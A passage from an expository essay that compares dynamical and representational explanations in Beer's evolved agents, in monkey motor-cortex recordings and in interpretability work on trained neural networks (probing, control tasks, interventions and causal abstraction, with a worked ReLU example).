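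Beer and colleagues later evolved similar networks to associate temperatures with food. Networks that had to learn a discrete set of temperatures again behaved like finite state machines. In another version of the task, the temperature could take any value within a range. A finite state machine can represent such a value only approximately, so the accuracy of a finite-state description depends on the task as well as the network.

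### An agent that compares two sizes

In 2015 Beer and Paul Williams published a more direct comparison. Their agent watches a cue object fall and then a second object, which it has to catch or avoid depending on which of the two was larger. Its network is again a set of coupled differential equations with evolved constants. The cue is gone by the time the agent has to decide, so the task concerns something absent in Clark and Toribio's sense.

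The dynamical analysis follows the states of the neurons through time, with a separate trajectory for each cue size. Beer and Williams found the attractors at a given moment by holding the agent's sensory input constant at its value at that moment. Early in the second object's fall, there is a single attractor and all the trajectories head towards it. Later there are two. This change is a *bifurcation*, and the trajectories separate into two bundles, one leading to catching and the other to avoiding. The attractors keep moving while the agent moves, because its movements change what it sees.

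For the other analysis, Beer and Williams used *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Suppose the cue has eight possible sizes, all equally likely. If a neuron has a different level of activity for each size, it carries 3 bits of information about size. If it only distinguishes the four smaller sizes from the four larger ones, it carries 1 bit. Beer and Williams calculated this at each moment, so they could follow information about the cue's size from neuron to neuron and see which neurons still carried it after the cue had gone. They also found a neuron that carried information about the relative size of the two objects. It carried the most when the catching and avoiding trajectories were furthest apart.

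The information analysis thus located the trace of the cue, and the dynamical analysis explained how a small difference in that trace leads to opposite movements. Neither analysis could easily have replaced the other. Finding that a neuron carries 3 bits about the cue does not show how that information affects the agent's movement. A plot of the trajectories shows that they separate, but relating the separation to cue size requires knowing the cue size for each trajectory.

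The two analyses also differ in scope, because a trajectory describes a single trial and mutual information is a property of a whole set of trials. If the experimenters had used only one cue size, every neuron would have carried zero bits about cue size, even though the network would have behaved exactly the same way on any trial with that cue. Examining one run, however closely, therefore could not reveal how many bits a neuron carries.

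Something can also carry information without being a representation. The warmth of a steam engine's bearings, for example, carries information that nothing uses. A neuron's trace of the cue is a representation by Chemero's definition only if the rest of the network uses it and it evolved for this purpose. Both are plausible in this agent. But the equations predict every movement without these additions, even though the task involves an absent object. This is a small success for the dynamical side, because its critics thought it was weakest on tasks of this kind.

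In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer compares the two theories to lenses for looking at any system, and thinks it is a mistake to ask which is right. He also accepts that using either one takes work. In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, he argues that the mathematical idea of a dynamical system is, on its own, too weak to be a scientific theory of anything.

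### Choosing what to hold constant

Both studies treat changing inputs as constant for part of the analysis, which is called a *quasistatic approximation*. The standard treatment of the governor does this too, since its equation for the arms takes the engine's speed as given even though the arms help determine that speed. Two philosophers of science have argued from these three cases that modelers choose what to treat as fixed, what to treat as varying, and where to draw the line between a system and its surroundings, so a dynamical model doesn't simply record how everything in the system changes.

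The philosophers use this to explain why the finite state machine is more than a convenient fiction. The analysis with constant inputs had already found separate basins, so the division into discrete states is not arbitrary, as it would be if the equations described only unstructured, continuous change. We can therefore check whether the machine's transitions match the network's movements between basins.

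Van Gelder argued that any division of the governor's operation into steps would be arbitrary because the governor moves smoothly. The three-neuron network's state also changes smoothly, yet its operation can be divided into steps non-arbitrarily. We therefore can't rule out a computational description of a system just because it obeys differential equations.

The argument gives weaker support to inner representations, because it concerns how a model represents a network, not whether the network's state represents edible food. Someone could hold the input S constant and find the attractors without knowing that S was a smell. Prediction also doesn't require holding anything constant, since a computer can update the agent and its environment together, step by step. The attractors found by holding the input constant help people understand the result, as the phase portrait does for C2.

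### Two equations for motor cortex

For motor cortex, nobody has the full equations. Most theories have held that its neurons represent features of a movement, such as its direction or speed. In mathematical form, the firing rate of neuron n at time t is

rₙ(t) = fₙ(direction, speed, target position, …)

The function fₙ is the neuron's *tuning*. In a simple version, a neuron that prefers movements to the right fires in proportion to (1 + cosα)/2, where α is the angle between the hand's movement and rightward. It fires at its full rate when the hand moves right, at half that rate when the hand moves straight up, and not at all when the hand moves left.

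The alternative is to treat the whole population as a dynamical system that produces movement:

dr/dt = f(r) + u(t)

Here r is the list of all the neurons' firing rates and u is input from elsewhere. The first equation relates a neuron's firing to the movement, while the second relates the population's firing to its firing a moment earlier. In the second, any tuning is a by-product. According to the review *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), this second view is now found throughout systems neuroscience.

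Tuning is only one kind of representational hypothesis. Neural activity could represent a planned reach even if no single neuron had a stable preferred direction. The dispute over motor cortex therefore tests one particular claim about what neurons represent, and refuting that claim would not rule out other representational hypotheses.

### Rotations during reaching

Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues compared the two views in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), using recordings from four monkeys. They analysed 469 single neurons, along with 364 further recordings from electrode arrays in two of the monkeys. The monkeys saw a target, waited for a signal and then reached for the target. Two made only straight reaches, and the others also made curved ones around barriers. Each dataset covered 27 to 108 kinds of reach.

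A pendulum's state goes round in a loop if one plots its position against its velocity. Churchland and colleagues looked for something similar in the neurons. They first reduced the activity of the population to the six patterns that accounted for most of its variation. They then looked for the plane in which the state came closest to obeying

dx₁/dt = −ax₂ and dx₂/dt = ax₁

The squared distance from the centre, x₁² + x₂², changes at a rate of 2x₁(−ax₂) + 2x₂(ax₁), which is zero. A state that obeys these equations therefore moves round a circle at a radians per second.

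For about the first 200 milliseconds of movement activity, the state rotated in the same direction for every reach, even when the arm moved in opposite directions. The plane with the strongest rotation accounted for 28% of the variation in the data on average, and two or three such planes together accounted for 50 to 70%. The activity of simulated neurons did not rotate consistently, whether they were tuned to velocity or to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Neither did the recorded activity of the muscles.

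Rotation would explain why a single neuron's preferred direction can change between preparation and movement. While a monkey waits, a neuron may fire most before reaches to the right, but during the movement it may fire most for reaches to the left. On average, a neuron's preferences before and during the movement are almost uncorrelated, which is odd if the neuron represents a direction. Suppose instead that the neuron's rate depends on cos(at + φ), where the monkey's preparation sets the starting phase φ for each reach. Half a turn later, the rate depends on −cos φ, so the reach that made the neuron fire most now makes it fire least.

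Churchland and colleagues also built a model that generates muscle activity by adding a fast rotation (2.8 cycles per second for one dataset) to a slow one. It matched the activity of a shoulder muscle with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99. They fitted the model by adjusting the size and phase of the rotations for each reach, but kept the frequencies fixed. The model therefore predicts that a faster reach involves a larger neural rotation at the same speed, whereas most theories of motor cortex imply that neural activity should unfold faster when the arm moves faster.

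They tested this in two monkeys that had learned to reach quickly or slowly depending on the colour of the target. In one, the state rotated at 8.8 radians per second for fast reaches and 9.8 for slow ones; in the other, it rotated at 12.2 and 13.5. The rotations were therefore no quicker for fast reaches, but they were larger. The team had already published other analyses of recordings from both monkeys, so they were predicting a pattern that they had not yet looked for in existing data. Still, the two views predicted different patterns, and the recordings matched the dynamical prediction.

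### Can tuned neurons rotate too?

The simulated neurons in this comparison all responded to the movement with the same delay, although the delays of real neurons had a standard deviation of about 70 milliseconds in one well-known set of recordings. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, simulated 200 velocity-tuned neurons with this spread of delays, for reaches in 13 directions.

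The population state of these neurons did rotate. If every neuron follows the same time course, the state moves out along a line and back. If some neurons peak early and others late, the state first moves in the direction of the early ones and then swings towards the late ones, making a loop. Michaels and colleagues measured rotation by dividing the fit of a purely rotational law by the fit of the best linear law of any kind. The ratio was 0.79 for the tuned neurons and 0.77 for recordings from one of Churchland's monkeys, so finding rotations is not enough to decide between the two views.

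Michaels and colleagues devised another test. They shuffled each neuron's responses across reaches, separately for each neuron, then kept swapping responses until the overall relationships between neurons were at least 95% similar to the original. In the tuning model, neurons that respond early still do so after the shuffling, so the rotations should survive. In the dynamical model, each reach has its own starting phase, which all the neurons share. The shuffling destroys this shared phase, so the rotations should weaken.

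As expected, the activity of the tuned neurons rotated about as strongly after shuffling as before (p = 0.71). The original rotations were stronger than the shuffled ones by 3.2 standard deviations in the dynamical model and by 4.1 in the monkey's neurons (p < 0.001 for both). The result was less clear for neurons tuned to several features of movement with varying delays (p = 0.09), and the test can miss some kinds of dynamical system. The monkey result is good evidence against simple velocity tuning, but weaker evidence against tuning models in general.

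The same study showed why tuning had looked so convincing. An artificial network trained to produce reaches had no built-in tuning, and its units changed their preferred directions during the movement. Yet Michaels and colleagues could recover its movements using the *population vector*, which sums the units' preferred directions, weighted by their activity. Being able to decode direction from neurons is therefore poor evidence that they work by encoding it. The decoding still predicts movement, however, and Michaels and colleagues acknowledge that the representational view has been indispensable in developing prostheses for paralysed people, where the aim is to predict an intended movement from a limited number of neurons.

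### Lebedev's objection

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, doubted that the rotations reveal any mechanism. They reanalysed 218 of Churchland's recordings across 108 kinds of reach and sorted the neurons by when they fired most. The neurons peaked in roughly the same order for every kind of reach, and they argued that the rotations reflect only this order.

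To support this, Lebedev and colleagues simulated 218 neurons whose activity was unrelated to movement. Each neuron produced a single bump of activity 1 millisecond after the previous neuron's, and the size of the bump was random for each condition. Once the starting time also varied between groups of conditions, Churchland's method produced neat circles. It produced none when all the neurons fired together. They add that the method would yield rotations even in combined recordings from different monkeys, whose neurons don't form a single dynamical system.

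Lebedev and colleagues also reject the shuffling test. Churchland's method begins by subtracting each neuron's average response across all reaches. If shuffling makes the population's responses nearly the same for every reach, the subtraction leaves little except noise, and the circles could disappear for that reason alone. When Lebedev and colleagues shuffled the real data and then delayed the responses by 100 milliseconds for half the reaches, the circles came back.

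That last result is less damaging than it looks. The delay was the same for every neuron, so it created a difference between one half of the reaches and the other that the whole population shared. The shuffling had removed this kind of difference, and the test was meant to detect it. But Lebedev and colleagues are right that a consistent order of firing is enough to produce a rotation, and that such an order can have many causes, including signals passing through a series of processing stages.

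The objection doesn't restore the tuning view, since neither a fixed order of firing nor a rotation is a code for direction. A fixed sequence could account for the constant speed of rotation across fast and slow reaches, but that would still leave unexplained why the sequence keeps the same pace when the arm moves faster.

Later work suggests that rotations are more widespread and less specific to generating movement than they first appeared. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* describes an experiment in which monkeys had to hold an arm in place while a device pushed it. Rotations appeared in motor cortex and in the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body, so they could arise from a feedback loop between the brain and the arm. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* attributes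 rotations to waves of activity crossing the cortex. It also lists studies that have used Churchland's method on areas far removed from reaching, such as the primary visual cortex.

The rotations are also missing from some places where a general theory of movement would need them. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* (Suresh, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) used several methods and found no such dynamics when monkeys grasped objects. *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex* (Lara, Cunningham and Churchland, 2018) found that a neighbouring area behaves differently from motor cortex even during reaching. The success with reaching therefore can't simply be extended to grasping, though these results don't refute the dynamical view, because a system can obey an equation for dr/dt without rotating.

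### Asking monkeys to reverse the sequence

If neurons always fire in the same order, their connections may force them to, or the monkeys may just always be doing the same kind of thing. To find out, Emily Oby and colleagues (*Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, 2025) asked monkeys to produce a different order. They started from network models' prediction that if the connections between neurons shape the time course of their activity, an animal should find that time course hard to violate.

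Researchers used a brain-computer interface, which turns activity in motor cortex into movements on a screen, to show monkeys the natural path of their neural activity and challenge them to follow it in reverse. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the team worked, the monkeys could not change the sequences of neural activity, even with visual feedback and the promise of a reward.

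Suppose the natural path of the neural state r obeys dr/dt = Mr, where M summarises the effect of the connections. To travel the same path backwards at the same speed, the state has to obey dr/dt = −Mr. With an input u, this requires Mr + u = −Mr, so u must be −2Mr. The input has to oppose the network's own effect at every moment and be twice as strong. The monkeys' failure to reverse the path suggests that they could not produce such an input.

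This is the dispute's clearest case of a prediction made before the experiment, and it came from the dynamical side. A theory on which neurons only encode the direction of movement gives no reason to expect the difficulty, since a monkey that can intend to move right and then left can also intend the reverse. But a tuning theory with fixed delays, like the one Michaels and colleagues simulated, can accommodate the result, because its early neurons fire first whatever the movement and so the sequence can't run backwards in that model either.

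The result also leaves open whether the states in the sequence stand for anything. Most people can recite the alphabet quickly but struggle to say it backwards. This difficulty comes from how they learned the letters, and doesn't show that the sounds they make aren't letters.

Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, interprets the experiment as showing that these dynamics cannot change rapidly, which allows for slower change with practice. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* (July 2026) followed a man with paralysed limbs as he learned to type through a brain-computer interface. As his skill improved, the paths of his neural activity became more compact. An account of motor cortex that covers weeks of practice would therefore need equations for how f itself changes.

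### What comes in from outside

The equation for dr/dt contains both the input u and the network's own dynamics. Churchland and colleagues emphasised the dynamics. On their account, preparation sets a starting state, and most of the activity during movement follows from that state. If the input were zero and noise negligible, two movements that began from the same state would be identical.

Movements of different durations would therefore have to differ in their starting states, their inputs or both. *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that neural population dynamics vary with duration when people control a brain-machine interface.

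If the difference comes at least partly from the input, someone who records only motor cortex needs to know what that input will be to predict how long a movement will last. Other parts of the brain presumably supply the input, and a complete account of those parts would predict it without mentioning content. Until such an account exists, the best guide to the input is the duration the participant has been asked to produce, much as Kelso and colleagues used their instructions to set the intended phase of the fingers.

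Researchers who study planning still describe such signals in representational terms. In *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands* (2025), two monkeys used a brain-computer interface to move a cursor to a corner of a virtual cube. The target vanished before they were allowed to move, so that the experimenters could study planning without a visible target. A dynamicist can treat the activity during this delay as the starting state for the movement. To match starting states to movements, the dynamicist would sort the trials by the corner the monkey had to remember.

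## Testing a representational claim about a trained network

The equations of a trained neural network are known, whereas neuroscientists have to estimate those of motor cortex from recordings. The network has layers of units, and each unit's activation is a number calculated from the activations in the layer before. Training sets the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. After training, the weights stay fixed and serve as the law of change, while the activations are the state. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the output for any input, read every activation, and set any activation to a different value.

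The complete causal account therefore exists before anyone interprets the network. Someone who has the input and the weights and can run the calculation will predict the same output whether or not they know what an activation stands for. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine neuroscientists with this kind of access to a brain and ask what work would remain before they could explain thought and behaviour. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have thought that a lot of work would remain. Researchers already have this access to artificial networks, where only computing resources limit what they can observe or change.

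Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think the remaining task is to find explanations that compress a network's behaviour and help people understand how it generalises to unfamiliar inputs. They also distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network from one whose steps match the steps inside it. A claim about what an inner state represents concerns those internal steps, so matching the network's outputs is not enough to support it.

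### A processor with every transistor on record

An earlier study, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), shows that complete access to a system can reveal little about it. It applied the usual methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Others had already photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and the resulting simulation was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

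Jonas and Kording removed the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time and checked whether each of three video games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need and another does not, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor's function is specific to Donkey Kong because only that game needs it. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although they knew that these transistors had no direct role in setting it.

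An engineer would say that the chip's registers hold numbers and that an arithmetic unit adds the contents of two registers when it receives an add instruction. In this description, some of the chip's states stand for numbers, so we can predict that putting 5 and 7 into the registers and giving the add instruction will produce 12, whichever game is running. The removals and the brightness curves did not lead to such a description.

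This counts against the methods, not the simulation, which predicted every voltage. The test was also hard, because the games used many of the chip's functions at once and Jonas and Kording simulated only their startup. Even so, the brightness result is a reason for caution about inferring what a part represents from what it correlates with. Jonas and Kording recommend trying such methods on systems that people already understand.

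### Saying what would refute the claim

Suppose a language model, a network trained to predict the next word in a text, receives the words "The keys to the cabinet". A good model will assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". Someone might claim that the activations in a middle layer represent whether the subject is singular or plural. The activations are then the vehicle, and the subject's grammatical number is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" for both. This makes it easy to confuse what a network represents with where it represents it.

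Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- *Information*: the pattern bears information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property.

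A task here is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition. They are close to conditions that Shea and Millikan would accept.

The claim about the subject fails the information criterion if nobody can tell singular from plural subjects by looking at the activations. If changing the activations from plural to singular doesn't affect the verb, the claim fails the use criterion, at least for this task.

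A tester should also write down the rival contents in advance. For example, the activations might track the number of the noun nearest to the verb, "cabinet", rather than the number of the subject. The test therefore needs sentences that begin with phrases like "The keys to the cabinet", where the two nouns differ in number. In "The key to the cabinet" both nouns are singular, so adding more sentences of that kind wouldn't distinguish the two contents.

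*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts the criteria of information and use but objects to defining representation relative to a task, because this makes claims about it less general. The same activations might help the model choose both "are" and, later in the text, "they". On Harding's approach, these would be two claims about representation, one for each task. Separating them is inconvenient for a theory of representation but useful for testing, because evidence about how the model chooses verbs does not show how it chooses pronouns.

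### Training a probe

Researchers usually test for information by training a probe. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and outputs "plural" if the total passes a threshold. Researchers choose the numbers using sentences whose subjects they have labelled singular or plural, then test the probe on other sentences.

A large enough probe can score highly by memorising which words go with which labels, even if the network has done nothing useful with the words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang therefore trained the same type of probe on a *control task*, in which every word has a label chosen at random. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

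Suppose a large probe scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on random ones, while a linear probe scores 95% and 70%. The linear probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity (the gap between its two scores) is 25 points instead of 5, so its success is better evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech and found that linear probes were more selective than more complex ones of similar accuracy.

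A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still treats high selectivity as a sign that a network encodes a property. Others have doubted that the control task isolates the probe's contribution. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Tiago Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task rewards pure memorisation more than the real task does, because it gives a word like "love" only one label, although the word can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when probes read a network with random weights. The control score thus depends on the network as well as the probe, so subtracting it from the real task's score does not leave a clean measure of what the network encodes.

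Controls work better when researchers design them to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate hidden states that lead to success from those that lead to failure. States at some positions succeed more often than states at others, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. This keeps the success rate at each position but randomizes which states are labeled successful, so a probe that beats the control must be using information besides position.

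The right comparison for a layer may also be a simpler baseline, such as the input word. The word "keys" is plural, so a probe might detect number just as well from the word alone. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much a representation adds to what a probe can get from such a baseline.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and, using a standard analysis, found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result from a version of the language model BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. It received 300 sentences from film reviews, and some patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also scored better than one would expect from an untrained network.

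The number of correlations tested is part of the explanation. If a researcher checks 1,000 and accepts any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, about 50 will pass even if none is real. The paper acknowledges that standard statistical corrections for this would remove most of these correlations.

Other false positives are harder to remove, because an untrained network still carries information about its input. If its activations differ for "wonderful" and "awful", a probe can learn which goes with positive reviews. The probe then detects real information that the network's training did not produce. *The Dead Salmons* recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and counting only what the trained network adds. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, or compare versions saved at different stages of training, to find where and when a property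 becomes readable.

### Changing the activations

Even a probe that passes every control only shows that someone outside the network can read the property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there. They need an intervention to show that changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, and the result holds only for the conditions they tested. It does not show that they have found the only mechanism for refusal. Joshi and colleagues note that a probe can be very accurate even when pushing the activations in the direction it found does not reliably change behaviour.

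One way to test whether a network uses information about a property is to remove that information and check whether the network's behaviour changes. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Yanai Elazar and colleagues do this by removing the information that linear probes can detect. They acknowledge that this leaves any information that only a non-linear probe could detect. Removing information about one property can also remove information about others, because several properties may be encoded together in the same activations.

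A lack of change is also hard to interpret, because networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. If researchers disable one, another may take over. Similarly, changing a single unit in the 21-unit agent rarely affected its movement, although the units together controlled it.

An *interchange intervention* is more specific. Researchers record some of the network's activations on one input and insert them into a run on another. In the example, they could take the relevant activations from "The key to the cabinets" and insert them while the model processes "The keys to the cabinet". If the activations represent a singular subject and the model uses them to choose the verb, it should now rank "is" above "are". If they track the nearest noun instead, they carry a plural, so the swap should not change the model's prediction from "are" to "is".

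### When a simpler model matches the network

The claim about the subject concerns one state. A more ambitious claim describes how several states work together, for instance that a network compares two things, then two others, and then the results. Such a claim is a small causal model, with a set of variables and a rule for each one. Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network implements that causal model.

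Call the detailed model L and the simpler one H. We need a translation τ from states of L to states of H, and a translation ω from interventions on L to interventions on H. H is an abstraction of L under these translations if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i)).

In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate its state, or translate the intervention and make it on the simpler model. Geiger and colleagues define a *constructive abstraction* as one where each variable of the simpler model, H, corresponds to its own separate group of variables in the network, L.

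Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation is the same in both pairs. The correct answer is "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and "no" if they match within only one.

The simple model is a circuit with seven variables. A₁ to A₄ are the inputs, each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, and B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

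The detailed model is a network with 13 variables: four inputs x₁ to x₄, two rows of four hidden units, and an output Y. It is a smaller version of a handmade network in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). Each hidden unit and the output apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The first row is

p₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), p₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), p₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), p₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

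The second row and the output are

q₁ = ReLU(p₁ + p₂ − p₃ − p₄), q₂ = ReLU(p₃ + p₄ − p₁ − p₂), q₃ = ReLU(p₁ + p₂), q₄ = ReLU(p₃ + p₄),

Y = ReLU(q₁ + q₂ − 0.99q₃ − 0.99q₄).

In the translation, each xᵢ determines Aᵢ. B₁ is 1 if p₁ = p₂, B₂ is 1 if p₃ = p₄, and C is 1 if Y is 0. The second row has no counterpart in the circuit.

The last two weights have to be negative. For the input (0, 1, 0, 1), both pairs are mismatched, so the answer should be 1. In the network, q₁ and q₂ are 0 while q₃ and q₄ are 1. With weights of −0.99, the total is −1.98. ReLU turns this into 0, which correctly translates to C = 1. With weights of +0.99, Y would be 1.98 and the answer would be wrong.

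In the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second does not. The first row is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the second is (0, 1, 0, 1), so Y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the network's answer is 0. To intervene, we run the network on another input that ends in (1, 1), such as (0, 1, 1, 1), where p₃ and p₄ are both 0. We then put these two values into the run on (1, 1, 0, 1). The corresponding intervention in the circuit is to set B₂ to 1.

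| Run | p₃, p₄ | Y | Network's answer | B₁, B₂ | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) with p₃ and p₄ from (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Both models change their answer from 0 to 1. The network gives 0 for each of the two inputs on its own, so copying the second run's answer would have given 0. The circuit predicts 1 because the new run combines a matching first pair with a matching second pair.

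The same holds for every swap of this kind. With inputs of 0 and 1, p₁ + p₂ and p₃ + p₄ are each 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatched one. Y is above 0 only when the two sums differ, which is when the circuit outputs 0.

The network also contains readable information that it does not use. When the second pair is (1, 0), p₃ is 1 and p₄ is 0, and these values are swapped when the pair is (0, 1). A probe could therefore identify the larger member of a mismatched pair with perfect accuracy. But the next row uses only the sum of p₃ and p₄, so swapping their values never affects the answer.

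The new values should come from a real run because the translation may not cover states that no input can produce. For example, no input sets both p₃ and p₄ to 1. If we set them to 1 by hand, they are equal and so count as a match under the rule for B₂, but their sum is 2, so the network treats them as a mismatch.

### Finding the variables in a trained network

In this small network, each pair has its own hidden units by design. Training rarely separates units this cleanly. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the equality task, they could not match the circuit's variables to separate groups of units. They succeeded after rotating the activation space, which means describing the same state along different axes.

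The small network shows why this can help. We can describe the second pair by p₃ + p₄ and p₃ − p₄ instead of p₃ and p₄ (up to a constant factor, this is a rotation). On inputs of 0 and 1, the sum indicates whether the pair matches, and the difference indicates which member is larger. The network uses the sum but not the difference, although each unit contributes to both.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) searched for a suitable rotation automatically, by training it to make the effects of swaps match the circuit's predictions. The paper concluded that the network had learned representations of the two equalities that do not break down into representations of the four objects. The network had therefore learned something like the circuit that psychologists had proposed.

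A sceptic can accept this result without mentioning representation, because the rules for B₁, B₂ and C would work the same way whatever we called them. Geiger and colleagues say that content comes from a variable's role, once we settle what the inputs and outputs stand for. If x₃ and x₄ stand for two facial expressions, B₂ carries information about whether the expressions match, and the system uses that information to produce its answer. That satisfies Harding's first two criteria, but Egan could describe the same facts as a mathematical function and some correlations.

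### What makes a state mistaken

Harding includes misrepresentation because people often want to explain a network's failures. In one of her imagined examples, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it has misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can test this by changing the relevant activations so that the rest of the network treats the word as a noun. The explanation gains support if BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical, but if it doesn't, the error probably has another cause.

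The 13-variable network can also give a wrong answer when its inputs are not limited to 0 and 1. For (0, 1, 0, 0.004), both pairs are mismatched, so the right answer is 1. But q₁ is 0.996, q₃ is 1 and q₄ is 0.004, which gives Y = 0.996 − 0.99 × 1.004, or about 0.002. The network's answer is therefore 0, as it would be if the second pair matched.

One could say that the network misrepresents 0 and 0.004 as equal, or that it correctly represents whether one pair's difference is less than about 0.5% of the other's. The second description fits the network's behaviour exactly and leaves no error to explain. Geiger and colleagues see this as a general problem. If we always choose the simple model that fits best, a network can never misrepresent anything, so we need a reason to prefer a model that fits slightly worse. They suggest that the worse-fitting model might be simpler, or that the larger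 system might treat the odd answer as an error and tend to correct it.

The training task might also settle whether an answer is an error. If someone trained the network to detect exact equality, its answer for 0.004 is wrong by the standard used in training. The training task is less helpful for language models. A forum post, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, objects that a representation should be wrong "by its own lights", and that a model which predicts the next word well seems to be working correctly. If people often write something false, a model that gives it a high probability is predicting well.

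Some authors do not use misrepresentation as a criterion. *Representation in large language models* argues that misrepresentation alone explains nothing and need not be part of a test for representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the criterion redundant for beliefs and instead asks, among other things, whether the supposed beliefs are accurate and whether the model uses them. This disagreement changes little for the "waltzes" example, because both sides can agree to alter the activations and see whether the network then accepts the sentence.

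### Mappings that fit almost any algorithm

Whether causal abstraction holds depends on which translations people allow. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with another circuit for the equality task, which has a variable D₁ for whether the first pair matches and a variable D₂ for the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, so the circuit has no separate variable for whether the second pair matches.

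We can still recover that fact by comparing D₁ with D₂. If the first pair matches and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. A translation can therefore define B₂ as "D₁ equals D₂", and under this translation the circuit implements the original circuit. But setting D₁ alone does not affect the output, so to set B₁ to 0 while leaving B₂ free to depend on A₃ and A₄, we have to replace the rule for D₂ with a new one.

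Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If any translation is allowed, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
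- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that ordinary networks come close to meeting the conditions on layers.

If a layer keeps all inputs distinct, its state identifies the input. A flexible enough translation can compute from that state what the algorithm would do, then produce a state that makes the later layers give the right answer. The translation then performs the computation that people attribute to the network. This problem is worse than the triviality that Putnam and Searle pointed out, because the translation reproduces the effects of interventions as well as the ordinary sequence of states.

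Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations. They tested each one on inputs not used to train it, measuring how often the network gave the algorithm's predicted answer after a swap. For a network trained on the equality task, linear translations worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. A non-linear translation worked almost perfectly in all of these layers, so the variables no longer seemed easier to find in the early ones. With the most complex translation, even an untrained network gave the predicted answer after over 80% of swaps.

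They did the same with language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has an inner variable for the order of the names. A non-linear translation perfectly matched this algorithm to models with random weights, which could not do the task.

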